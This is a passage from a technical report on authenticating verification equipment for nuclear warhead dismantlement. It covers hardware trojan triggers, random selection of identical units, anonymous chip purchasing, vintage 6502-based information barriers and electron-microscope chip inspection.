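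Kryukov and colleagues do not discuss triggers that arise inside the processor, but their requirements make some of them possible. The processor needs a timer to control the stages of a measurement, and a shadow processor could use the timer too. It could also count measurements. Erasing the memory after each session would prevent a documented component from keeping a count from one session to the next, but it might not clear a hidden memory. Even within one session, a count could reveal when the first real item is measured if the procedure always begins with a calibration and a background measurement. Letting the monitor change the order or insert extra tests would weaken this trigger.

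The measured radiation is the hardest trigger to exclude, because the shield has to let the detector's signal through. In principle, a dummy that emits a distinctive combination of gamma rays could activate a shadow processor and receive a pass. TRIS reduces each spectrum to 17 energy groups. Even if each group could only be high or low, there would be 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible patterns, and the full spectrum allows many more. Inspectors could test only a small fraction of them with real sources.

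The spectrum might also help a shadow processor tell a test from an inspection. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) notes that inspectors can use only unclassified reference materials, which may be quite unlike the items they need to verify. A shadow processor could behave correctly for anything that resembled a reference source.

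The VNIITF design still makes an attack harder. Without an outside channel, the attacker cannot tell the chip during the inspection to falsify a result, so the attacker must set the trigger condition when preparing the chip. That requires knowing the schedule, the procedure or the items in advance. A foreign chip maker would probably lack this knowledge, but a host that prepared its own equipment would have it. Shielding therefore works best with parts that neither party could have prepared for an attack.

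### Hiding the mode from the measuring computer

If an instrument has an open and a closed mode, the mode is an obvious trigger for a trojan. Geelhood and colleagues therefore require that the system be unable to sense which mode it is in. Kryukov and colleagues do not describe such a design. Their computing module communicates with an external computer only in open mode, so a shadow processor might be able to identify the mode by detecting the connection.

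US laboratories had already built a system that addressed this problem. On 16 August 2000, Russian officials watched it measure the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the system checked six attributes and confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

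A separate circuit called the security watchdog enforced the mode. It used electrical relays, with no silicon chips or software (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000, *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier*). Opening a door cut the power to all the other equipment, which erased the working memory. After about 20 seconds, the watchdog restored power only if the detector held a modified container of unclassified material. The modified container pressed only one of two buttons, while an ordinary container pressed both.

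The watchdog connected to the measuring computers only through the power supply, so the computers received no signal identifying the mode or the type of container. This gave the monitor some assurance that the computers worked identically on test sources and classified items. But the computers still received the radiation data, so the separation could not prevent a trigger based on the item's spectrum.

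AVNG, the plutonium system that grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, applied the same principle differently. VNIIEF, another Russian weapons institute, built it in Sarov with US funding, following jointly written specifications. Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019) reports that the system relied more on software than the earlier US systems did and stood in a shielded room, whereas they used shielded boxes.

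*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes two computers. The control computer received signals from the door switches and from sensors that identified the type of container. The measurement computer could send data to the control computer but could receive none from it, so it performed the same operations on every item. The mode therefore could not trigger a trojan in the measurement computer, but the control computer had access to both the mode and the measurement data. If it also controlled the result lights, a hidden switch in it could alter the outcome after a correct measurement. The relay watchdog avoided this weakness because it handled no measurement data.

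VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the system correctly tested three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kg, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The four plutonium sources weighed between 1 and 3.5 kg. Operators also opened a door during a classified-mode run and switched off the power during a calibration, and the system shut down as intended.

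The US observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site and followed the work by telephone, then watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's recording, and once chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next. These steps linked the video to the events in the secure area, but they could not reveal a hidden function in the computers.

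### Prototypes without a treaty

Sandia continued this line of work after TRIS. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) dates the second version to 2011 and describes a third, which keeps the separate red and black sides. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a project that extends the separation by obtaining the hardware and its built-in software separately. Someone who tampers with the hardware might then know less about the program it will run.

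VNIITF's 2007 paper describes a processor under development and reports no tests of a finished unit. The system shown at Los Alamos in 2000 worked, but Geelhood and colleagues wrote a year later that the United States still lacked a prototype that a monitor could authenticate.

AVNG came closest to a jointly accepted instrument. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that adversaries can design equipment together, but that this project took much too long and lost time to staff turnover. Luke regards the joint measurements of plutonium standards as only a first step towards authentication. The Trilateral Initiative had ended seven years before the demonstration, and no inspection regime adopted the machine. Mayhew notes in *Verification Is Possible* that if the two states ever wanted the IAEA to use it for verification, the agency would still have to authenticate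 it for itself.

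## Random selection from a set of identical devices

AVNG showed that two weapons establishments could produce an instrument from a shared specification, but the monitor still had no settled way to check the machine that would measure a warhead. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues proposed checking future instruments by random selection from several identical copies. If the copies really are identical, whatever the monitor finds in a copy it takes home to study is also true of the copy used on the warhead, which it may not open.

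### The procedure in six steps

The parties first develop the instrument together, which reassures both because it leaves no black boxes in the design. The design has to suit a particular host, since secrecy rules and building requirements differ between countries. MacArthur and colleagues consider joint development only partly tested so far.

In the second step, the host certifies several finished copies in private. It has to examine them all because it does not know which one the monitor will choose. According to *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), the host tests for radio emissions, sound and stray signals on the cables, as well as indirect leaks, such as a short counting time that would reveal a strong radioactive source. Afterwards, only trusted staff may be alone with the equipment. These steps address the host's concern about leaks,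 but they also give a dishonest host time alone with every copy, when it could add a hidden switch.

The third step, random selection, addresses the monitor's concern that the host has tampered with the devices. The monitor randomly selects one copy to use and one or more to take home, and the parties store the rest under joint seal as spares. The host can accept this because the monitor is never alone with the unit that will measure the warhead.

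Custody becomes more demanding after selection. The host has guarded each copy since certifying it and must keep guarding the chosen one until the inspection, or the monitor could add a transmitter. The monitor must guard the same unit from the moment of selection, or the host could swap it. The monitor must also guard the copies it takes home until they reach its laboratory, so that the host cannot replace an altered copy with a clean one on the way.

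In the fourth step, the monitor inspects the unit privately in its own laboratory. The simplest test is to check the unit against the documented design, but the monitor may run any test it likes, including taking the unit apart. Tolk notes that such tests often destroy the sample, which never returns to use. Keeping the sample out of use also protects the host, because nothing the monitor has handled alone comes near a warhead.

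In the fifth step, the parties test the chosen unit together in the host's facility, shortly before the inspection. The test reassures the monitor that the unit works, but it cannot expose a hidden switch. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the tests that a host could allow. In the sixth step, the unit measures the declared item.

The 2012 procedure lists private inspection before use, whereas *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) allows the monitor to do it later. If the monitor waits for its laboratory's results before taking the measurement, the seals on the chosen unit have to hold until then. If it measures first, it may discover cheating only after the green light has come on.

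### A unit that has measured a secret stays behind

The monitor would learn most by dismantling the unit that gave the result, but the host will not allow it. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that no system or component that has recorded classified information may leave the host country, and that the monitor may not analyse it there either. Tolk likewise writes that random selection can happen at any stage of authentication, but only before the system has measured a sensitive item.

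The host may hesitate to release the equipment because it fears that a hidden memory might carry the measurements out. Hauck and colleagues suggest using cryptographic methods to scramble the stored information so that the host could release it. The host would have to trust that the scrambling reached every place where data could be, which is hard to establish if it already suspects hidden parts.

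At the next inspection, the monitor can either rely on its seals to show that nobody has altered the used unit since the last visit, or randomly select another from the spares. Tolk recommends using the best available seals and enclosures for any system that the monitor can no longer authenticate.

Even with this restriction, Kouzes and Fuller call random selection "perhaps the most powerful" authentication tool. Anyone who corrupts a module runs the risk that the monitor may choose it for private study. The monitor can also examine the module in its own laboratory for as long as it wants, rather than during a supervised visit to a weapons plant. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues think this could make complete reverse engineering possible. The host cannot be sure what tests the monitor will run, so it cannot design an alteration to pass them.

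Hauck and colleagues describe complete functional testing, if feasible, as the strongest form of authentication. That may be right for ordinary faults, but opening a unit at least gives the monitor a chance of finding a hidden switch.

### The odds for a cheat

Neither Los Alamos paper on the procedure calculates how much protection it gives, so the figures below are this report's own calculation. Suppose the host presents N copies and has altered k of them. The monitor uses one copy, chosen at random, and takes n others home. For now, assume that its inspection is perfect, so it recognises any altered copy it examines. The cheat succeeds only if the copy in use is altered and all the copies taken home are clean. The probability is

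(k/N) × C(N − k, n) / C(N − 1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor is the chance that the copy in use is altered. The second is the chance that the monitor draws its n samples entirely from the N − k clean copies, out of the N − 1 that remain.

When one of ten copies is used and two others are taken home as samples, altering more copies makes it more likely that the copy in use is altered but less likely that both samples are clean. The host does best by altering three. The copy in use is then altered with probability 3/10, and if it is, both samples are clean with probability 21/36, so the chance that both happen is 17.5 per cent.

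The result changes sharply if the inspection is weaker. The table below shows the host's chance of success when the monitor recognises each altered copy every time, half the time, or never.

| Copies altered, out of ten | Always recognised | Recognised half the time | Never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 17.8% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 23.5% | 30% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.5% | 40% |
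| 6 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 60% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 29.4% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |

If the monitor recognises an altered copy half the time, the host does best by altering six of the ten copies, which gives it about a 31 per cent chance of success. If the monitor cannot detect the alteration, the host can alter all ten and always succeed, however many copies the monitor takes home.

The middle column probably makes the monitor's chances look better than they are, because it assumes that the examinations are independent. A laboratory that misses a change in one copy may miss it in the next for the same reason, such as a microscope that cannot show that type of change. If there is an even chance that the method cannot detect the alteration at all, the host's best strategy is to alter every copy, which succeeds half the time.

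With ten copies and perfect inspection, taking five home to inspect instead of two cuts the host's best chance of cheating undetected from 17.5 to 10 per cent, but taking more than five does not lower it further. If the host alters a single copy, there is a one in ten chance that the monitor will put that copy to use, which leaves only clean copies to inspect. To keep the host's chance to 1 per cent, the parties would need at least 100 copies.

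These odds may still deter a host that fears exposure. If it alters three copies out of ten, a perfect inspection of two samples finds at least one of them 53 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the cheat succeeds. Altering only one copy lowers the chance of discovery to 20 per cent and the chance of success to 10 per cent. The strength of the deterrent depends on how much one success is worth to the host. If the parties keep the same unit for a long series of inspections, a single lucky draw could falsify all of them, whereas a new selection each time would make the host risk discovery repeatedly.

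### When every copy has the same flaw

The calculation so far assumes that the host alters finished copies one by one. But a change to the design files or to a chip's masks goes into every copy. Any copy the monitor draws will contain the change, so detection depends on whether the inspection can reveal it, and sampling more than one copy does not help.

A flaw in every device also defeats the easiest inspection, comparing the devices with one another. The exploding pagers in Lebanon were an example. The monitor needs an independent reference, such as the agreed layout or a chip from another source. A golden copy may not work if the parties built it from the same batch of parts as the other devices.

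A host with private access to finished instruments can alter a few and hope for a favourable draw. A chip maker usually does not know which chips will go into which instrument, so it would have to alter many or all of them. Random selection works well against the host's alterations because a component added by hand is often large enough to see. Detecting a change in the silicon of every chip depends almost entirely on how well a laboratory can examine a chip. Buying every chip from one production lot makes the copies more alike and reduces the danger from single altered chips, but it makes that examination more important.

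### Swapped units and steered choices

The calculation also assumes that the monitor chooses freely and that the units stay in place. If the host can swap the chosen unit after the draw, it can defeat the check every time, regardless of what the monitor finds in its laboratory. Hauck and colleagues examined these weaknesses after a May 2010 workshop at Los Alamos, where an organisational psychologist joined specialists in treaty verification and cryptography.

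A host could swap a unit without breaking a seal. People often miss changes in objects they are not attending to, and they overestimate their ability to spot them. A fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake could distract the inspectors for long enough to make the swap. Hauck and colleagues advise placing each unit in a tamper-indicating enclosure as soon as the monitor selects it, and setting clear limits on how inspectors and hosts interact.

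The host could also influence the choice itself through constraints that seem reasonable, such as a tight schedule or too few power sockets. An inspector in a hurry might take the two units with the longest power cords. Stage magicians use similar methods to get a spectator to pick a particular card. People tend to invent reasons for their choices afterwards, so the inspectors might never realise that the host had influenced them. These warnings come from general psychology and studies of magic. Hauck and colleagues say that nobody had yet examined such effects in authentication.

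The remedies are simple. Inspectors should decide as a group of equals and pick all the units they need at once, and only then settle which one to use and which to take home. They can also swap the units' roles at the last minute, or assign them with dice, a coin or a random number generator. If the host has altered one copy and steers it into the three that the monitor picks, assigning the roles with a fair die gives that copy a one-in-three chance of going into use and a two-in-three chance of going to the laboratory. Throwing the die in public would also protect the host, because a monitor that had tampered with one copy during joint construction could otherwise choose that copy for use.

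Kouzes and Fuller recommend unique tags on the units to reveal substitution, and video surveillance of the seals. A cheat would then have to defeat both at once. They also recommend formal procedures that define each party's role during the selection.

Those roles can cause disputes. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes an exercise in which the monitoring team did not expect to justify its authentication tasks or its reasons for rejecting equipment. The host team wanted an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could wrongly suggest that the host had broken the treaty. The monitors found this intrusive, and their refusals made the hosts doubt their sincerity.

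Private inspection makes such a dispute more likely, because the host cannot watch. A monitoring party that reports an altered chip may be telling the truth, may be mistaken, or may have altered the chip itself. The parties could open one of the jointly sealed spares together and look for the same flaw, which could help settle an allegation about the whole lot but would not settle one about a single copy.

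### Cost and experience

Random selection uses up equipment. Each round in the example takes three copies out of the stock, one for use and two for study. With two samples and perfect inspection, a cheat's best chance of success rises from 17.5 per cent with ten copies to 19 per cent with seven and 25 per cent with four. Kouzes and Fuller therefore call for buying enough copies at the start. They would also apply the method to repairs, with the monitor choosing one spare as the replacement and another for private study.

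Selecting modules instead of whole instruments lowers the cost. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues describe a neutron detector built from six polyethylene slabs, with a germanium detector underneath. Slabs are cheaper to duplicate than a complete detector and easier to ship. A complicated module is acceptable if the monitor can take it home, so small size becomes more important than simplicity, but very small modules are harder to keep track of. The monitor has to sample every type of module that could change the result, since a host may need to corrupt only one.

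In 2010, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues complained that people often treated random selection as a cure-all. They argued that it replaces shortages of time and access with a harder custody problem, especially for a large machine deep inside the host's territory, and leaves the authentication problem unsolved. Two years later, MacArthur and colleagues wrote that the full procedure could be cumbersome and expensive, and that how it would work in practice was not well understood.

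Treaty practice offers limited help, because the experience is mostly with equipment that the inspectors supplied. Under START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission rules gave the host up to five days to examine radiation detectors that inspectors brought. The host could partly dismantle a detector while the inspectors watched, if it did no damage. For New START, Sandia Lab News reports that Russia inspected the new American detectors for 30 days before approving them, and that Sandia built fewer than 24 sets. In both cases the host certified the monitor's equipment, which is easier than the monitor having to trust a sealed machine supplied by the host, and neither case required that.

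### The UK-Norway information barrier

The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, tested part of the approach with real hardware. It was the first collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them on verifying warhead dismantlement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire weapons, so the partners could not share warhead design information. According to Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, the purpose of their information barrier was to learn how two parties can build and keep joint confidence in verification equipment.

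*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes two prototypes built from one joint design, one by Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the other by two Norwegian institutes. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that compared the measured gamma rays with the declared material, then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The partners used cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope not used in a warhead's core, as a stand-in for plutonium.

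In June 2009, the partners used the prototypes in a mock inspection in Norway. They exchanged roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector. The barrier confirmed the cobalt source all four times the inspectors needed it. The inspection tested the measurement and the routine around it, but the participants only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment.

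The design provided for duplicate parts. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and could then examine the one that came out. This resembles random selection with modules, but if the host chooses the replacement after hearing the request, it can hand over a clean module for examination and install an altered one. The repair procedure proposed by Kouzes and Fuller prevents this because the monitor chooses both the replacement and a second spare to study.

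The two complete prototypes would have made a poor set for random selection. With one unit chosen for use and the other for inspection, a host that had altered one would get it into use undetected half the time, even if the inspection were perfect. The prototypes were more useful as evidence that two countries could independently build the same instrument from shared documents.

After a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that processed the data. Keeping the secret data in one module allowed more inspection than the rule that Hauck and colleagues assumed for whole systems. But the excluded module also ran the calculation that controlled the light, so it was the best place for a hidden switch. The monitor would have to check duplicates of that module before the measurement and rely on custody afterwards.

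Custody was difficult in the exercise. The inspectors protected rooms and containers with seals marked with random patterns of glitter. To check a seal, they switched rapidly between an old photograph and a new one, so that any difference would appear to blink. The comparison worked very well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. At times they outnumbered their escorts and could make measurements unsupervised, which in a real inspection would have threatened the host's custody of its equipment. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, concluded that seals for longer periods would need new ideas. A chosen instrument would need such a seal while it waited for laboratory results.

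The partners then built a version for plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams. The instrument checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. After improving the analysis, the team tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

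The team also wrote two versions of the software, both performing the same calculation, to see which would be easier to authenticate. One was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler to turn it into machine code. The other was in assembly language, like the software of VNIITF's processor.

By 2015, the partners described the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They found that authenticating equipment to both parties' satisfaction and then keeping custody of it was elaborate and time-consuming. Norwegian researchers continued to study the measurement method, and *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied it to used reactor fuel.

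Both prototypes contained standard commercial components, so the joint design did not cover the chips' internal circuits. If a manufacturer had altered a type of chip that both teams bought, the British and Norwegian units could have had the same flaw, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

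## Anonymous purchase, single lots and 1970s processors

A chip maker may have built the same flaw into every device. A treaty party can reduce this risk by choosing parts that its adversary had no chance to tamper with. It can buy them anonymously or use parts made before anyone had a reason to alter them.

### Blind buys

In 2007, Tolk recommended buying all hardware and software anonymously where possible, a practice known as a blind buy. The sellers of Hezbollah's pagers prepared a special consignment for their customer, which a seller cannot do without knowing who the customer is. To reach the right instrument, an attacker would have to alter a large share of all parts of that type on the market, and every altered part that went to another customer would raise the risk of discovery.

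Other government buyers use the same method. CSF Tools' *SR-5* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that lists "blind or filtered buys" and hiding a component's end use among supply-chain protections. A State Department (2007) handbook for US diplomatic posts bars staff from contacting the vendor of equipment bound for controlled access areas, the parts of a post with the tightest security. A central office makes a "blind procurement" for them instead. The anonymity has to last until delivery, however. The KGB probably reached the embassy typewriters in transit or at customs, when their destination was known.

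Tolk includes compilers, on which the monitor's check of the installed program depends. If both parties use the same corrupted compiler, it can add the same hidden function to the installed program and to the version that the monitor compiles for comparison. The two will match, and reading the source code will not reveal the function. Geelhood and colleagues suggest buying a second copy of the compiler anonymously and comparing the two byte for byte, although they prefer an open-source compiler. Kouzes and Fuller propose the same check for any mass-market commercial software. It works well for software because unaltered copies are identical, whereas no two chips are exactly alike.

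### One lot or several

Tolk also recommends buying enough microprocessors, memories and other critical chips to last the whole inspection regime. Once a treaty is in force, an adversary can find out which chips the instruments use and wait for replacement orders. The initial order has to cover working instruments, spares, archive copies and the units that random selection uses up. For as few instruments as Sandia built for New START, a few hundred of each chip might be enough, and an order that small need not attract attention.

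Tolk wants these chips to come from a single production lot (a batch manufactured together) where practical, because this simplifies inspection. A manufacturer may revise a chip without changing its name, so an inspector who found a difference between two lots would have to work out whether it came from a revision or from tampering. Chips from one lot should all be alike, so a chip that the monitor destroys in its laboratory is good evidence about the chips it uses. But one change to the lot's masks would affect every instrument in the regime.

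Suppose an adversary has a 1 per cent chance of compromising any lot, independently of the others. A regime that relies on one lot has a 1 per cent chance that all its instruments are compromised. If it spreads its instruments evenly over ten lots, the chance of at least one compromised lot rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, but each compromised lot affects only a tenth of the instruments. The expected share of compromised instruments is 1 per cent in both cases. Ten lots also give the laboratory about ten times as much to examine.

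A single lot is therefore the better choice if the laboratory can recognise an altered chip. If it cannot, using several lots limits the damage, and the monitor can measure the same item with instruments built from different lots to see whether they disagree. It is reasonable to assume the lots are independent only if they come from different makers, or at least from different masks.

Kryukov and colleagues advise using several manufacturers, which conflicts with buying a single lot if they mean buying the same chip from each. The two recommendations are compatible if the parties buy each type of chip in one lot but use a different manufacturer for each type. One corrupt manufacturer would then control only part of the instrument, and several manufacturers would have to cooperate to spread a shadow processor across several chips.

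### When anonymity fails

Anonymous purchase works best for a part that thousands of firms order. Germanium detectors and neutron counters have far fewer makers and customers, so a seller may guess who is buying. Ordinary commercial models have also become less suitable. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* that most commercial radiation detectors now have smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer. A party could buy one anonymously, receive the same product as other customers, and still have to reject it because of these features.

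Custom parts cannot be bought anonymously, because the manufacturer has to know what it is making and for whom. An FPGA partly avoids this problem, since the buyer can order a standard chip and add the specialised logic later. Even for standard parts, authentication rules can expose the buyer. Geelhood and colleagues want circuit diagrams, embedded code and a purchase history with lot numbers for every component, and asking a vendor for all of that sets the buyer apart from ordinary customers.

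The host may also insist on approving each purchase, or may supply the equipment itself. If the host is the supplier, a blind buy protects the host but does little for the monitor, which has only the host's word that the chips came from an ordinary shop. Representatives of both parties could choose a shop together at short notice and keep the chips under joint seal from then on. Even then, the manufacturer might have altered the whole product line, and a hostile state could use a jointly agreed parts list to choose which line to target.

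### A processor older than information barriers

Old parts can also help guard against tampering by the manufacturer. Kouzes and Fuller suggested in 2001 that an older generation of processor might be preferable because it is simpler. Kütt and Glaser went further in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). They built an information barrier around the MOS 6502, an 8-bit processor designed in the 1970s and used in many early home computers and arcade games. Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit boards and a sodium-iodide gamma-ray detector.

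In their main argument, Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that anyone put a useful flaw into a processor some forty years ago, before designers had specified the instrument, and that the flaw has stayed undetected since. To build in a hidden function that falsifies a warhead measurement, a manufacturer needs some idea of the instrument and the program it will run. The United States had already rehearsed warhead inspections in 1967, but work on one of the first information barriers, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, began only in the late 1980s, and nobody in the 1970s could have known that an inspection might one day depend on this particular chip.

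Using a 1970s processor gives stronger protection than buying a modern chip anonymously. An anonymous buyer today still has to trust that the maker has not altered every chip it sells in the hope that some will reach a sensitive use. The maker of a genuinely old chip had no such plan. However, this argument applies only to functions aimed at the measurement. A general weakness, deliberate or accidental, could have been in the chip from the start.

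The 6502's simplicity helps with that. Kütt and Glaser count 4,237 transistors, 1,019 of which act only as resistors. Slides by Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, give about 4 million for the processor in Sandia's TRIS and 3,510 for the 6502, so even this chip's count depends on the source and perhaps on what is counted.

The original design files are not available, but enthusiasts have reconstructed the circuit. The Visual 6502 project photographed the silicon and drew a complete schematic, which the MOnSter 6502 project used to build a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be better understood at this level. A small chip makes an extra gate easier to find but does not rule one out. The A2 trojan needed as little as one added gate, so Glaser overstates the case when he says in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era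 microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* that it would be basically impossible to build a backdoor into a chip so simple.

### What the prototype measured

The prototype works by comparison with a template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and then merges the channels into 12 broad bins. Twelve pieces of welding rod containing thorium surround the detector and give off gamma rays of a known energy, which the program uses to correct the energy scale. It then calculates

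χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the number of counts in bin i for the inspected item, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum covers all 12 bins. A small value means that the two spectra are alike. The item passes if χ² is below a threshold, which Kütt and Glaser set arbitrarily at 100 and which treaty parties would have to negotiate.

The reference item was a pair of cobalt-60 sources, and the invalid item was the same pair with a weak contribution from caesium-137. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. At 2,000 counts per second, which they expect from a warhead one metre away, a measurement takes two to three minutes.

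The test shows that a processor running at 1 MHz is fast enough for the job. But the test used small laboratory sources, so it does not show how well 12 bins would distinguish a real warhead from a careful imitation. Kütt and Glaser also did not ask an independent team to defeat the device.

Kütt and Glaser argue that such limited hardware leaves little room for hidden software, but most of the Apple IIe's 64 kilobytes of memory is unused. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more to run. They propose a simpler machine with only the processor and a few memory chips, and they are considering punched cards to hold the program and the template, because the holes are visible to anyone and the data on a card cannot change on its own.

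### Proving the age of a chip

The argument from origin fails if the chip is newer than it looks. A reader commenting on Hackaday's January 2018 article about the project objected that someone could hide a modern processor and storage in an old chip, where an X-ray would not reveal them. The 6502's features are about 600 times as wide as those of a 14 nm chip, so the same area of silicon could hold roughly 360,000 times as many transistors, or more than a billion. That is more than enough for a circuit that behaves exactly like a 6502 and also does something else.

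Old parts are sometimes substituted. Shirriff (2020), in *Inside a counterfeit 8086 processor*, describes buying a chip on eBay with the markings of a 1978 Intel 8086. Under the microscope, it was an unrelated chip, probably from the 1980s, with fewer than 1,000 transistors, compared with 29,000 in a genuine 8086. The seller had sold more than 215 of these processors and had 99.2 per cent positive feedback. Shirriff supposes that someone had relabelled worthless surplus stock, which would make this petty fraud rather than sabotage. A simple test would have exposed the chip because it could not have worked as a processor, but a state that wanted to deceive an inspector would supply one that worked.

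Kütt and Glaser suggested in 2017 that the monitor might bring its own vintage instrument, because the host could see it was too primitive to steal secrets. But a modern chip in the old case could store the whole spectrum, so the host would need proof that the electronics are old as much as the monitor does.

Their slides list four ways to show that a 6502 is genuine and suggest that one of them would be enough. Testing the chip's logic is the weakest, since a modern imitation would give the right answers until something triggered it. Documents can trace a chip to a particular owner or machine (one of their samples came from a 1982 arcade game), but a state can forge papers and replace a chip in an old machine. Forensic dating would have to date the silicon itself, because someone could have put newer silicon in a genuine 1970s package.

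Imaging is more promising. At 8 micrometres, the 6502's features are about 160 times larger than the 50-nanometre structures that X-rays cannot resolve. An inspector might therefore be able to use an X-ray microscope to compare every expected feature with the public photographs without damaging the chip. The inspector would also have to rule out added circuitry between those features, which requires enough resolution to see the finest circuit a forger could make, not just the 6502's coarse features. Opening the chip and examining the silicon under a microscope would give a much clearer answer but destroy the chip.

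Destroying a chip to inspect it gives good evidence about other chips only if they come from the same lot, and old processors seldom do. The five processors in Kütt and Glaser's slides carry dates from 1978 to 2012 and come from three manufacturers. A buyer would need to find a sealed box of old stock or image every chip without destroying it.

An old design does not make a newly manufactured chip more trustworthy, and the Western Design Center, an American company, still makes the 6502. The company estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Kütt and Glaser presented their idea publicly in 2017, and since then an adversary has had a reason to alter new 6502s or sell forged old ones. A government serious about the idea would do best to buy its stock quietly, long before any negotiation, and keep it under seal.

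The argument also does not cover the added boards. One contains a modern high-voltage module for the detector, which Kütt and Glaser chose mainly for safety and say they could replace with separate parts. The other contains an analog-to-digital converter, which turns each detector pulse into a number. A trojan there could alter the spectrum before it reached the 6502, and even a thorough study of the processor would not reveal it. Hackaday noted that almost everything on this board could have been on sale in the 1980s, but the parts in the prototype may have been made later. The parties would have to establish the age of the converter and of the Apple's other chips separately, without a public schematic as detailed as the one for the 6502.

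Polack and colleagues at Sandia instead accept an ordinary modern processor that neither side fully trusts. In their proposed design, data flows in one direction through a chain of simple modules. The processor receives only a histogram with a limited number of bins and cannot send commands back to the detector or the circuits that built the histogram. The parties could supply alternating modules, so each would control what went into and came out of the other's. The design limits how much the processor could learn or leak and keeps it from interfering with the measurement. But the processor still decides whether the item passes, so a hidden switch inside it could turn a fail into a pass.

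## Destructive inspection under the electron microscope

Random selection can give the monitor a sample chip to examine in its laboratory, and buying all the chips from a single lot makes that sample a good guide to the ones in use. The monitor still has to check whether the silicon matches the designers' circuit. The most direct way is to take the chip apart, photograph it with a scanning electron microscope and compare the images with the layout.

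### From a chip to a list of discrepancies

A digital chip consists mainly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as combining two signals into one. Design software draws on a library of hundreds of cell types, places copies of them in rows and wires them together. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps.

The cells' transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, under layers of metal wiring. Small vertical pieces of metal called vias connect one layer to the next. Most cell types have their own pattern of vias, so an inspector can identify a cell's type from the pattern.

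An electron microscope resolves details of a few nanometres, but only at the surface. Electrons do not travel far into the material, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024), so the inspector has to expose the layer of interest. There are two ways to do this, neither of which leaves a working chip. One is to start at the front and strip the wiring one layer at a time, taking a new set of pictures of each layer. The other is to start at the back and remove the silicon until the underside of the cells appears. This is quicker because all the cells are in one layer, but it shows little of the wiring above them.

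Puschner, Moos and colleagues took the second route in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical and photographed the exposed layer in thousands of overlapping tiles, which software stitched into one image. They then aligned that image with the layout file, which lists the position and type of every cell. The image was mirrored because it was taken from behind, and the stitching had stretched it into a slight trapezoid, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation.

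The software next cut the image into single cells and checked each against its label in the layout. Where the layout listed a filler cell, the software looked for vias, which would indicate an added logic cell. Where the layout listed a logic cell, the software compared the cell's image with a reference image of the same cell type from elsewhere on the chip. For cell types that looked very similar, it then compared the vias alone.

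### A test with known changes

Puschner and colleagues tested how well this works on complete chips by dividing the work between a red team, which made changes, and a blue team, which had to find them. Moos had designed four chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains, nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead. This produced mismatches between chip and file, much as tampering with a chip would if the file were correct.

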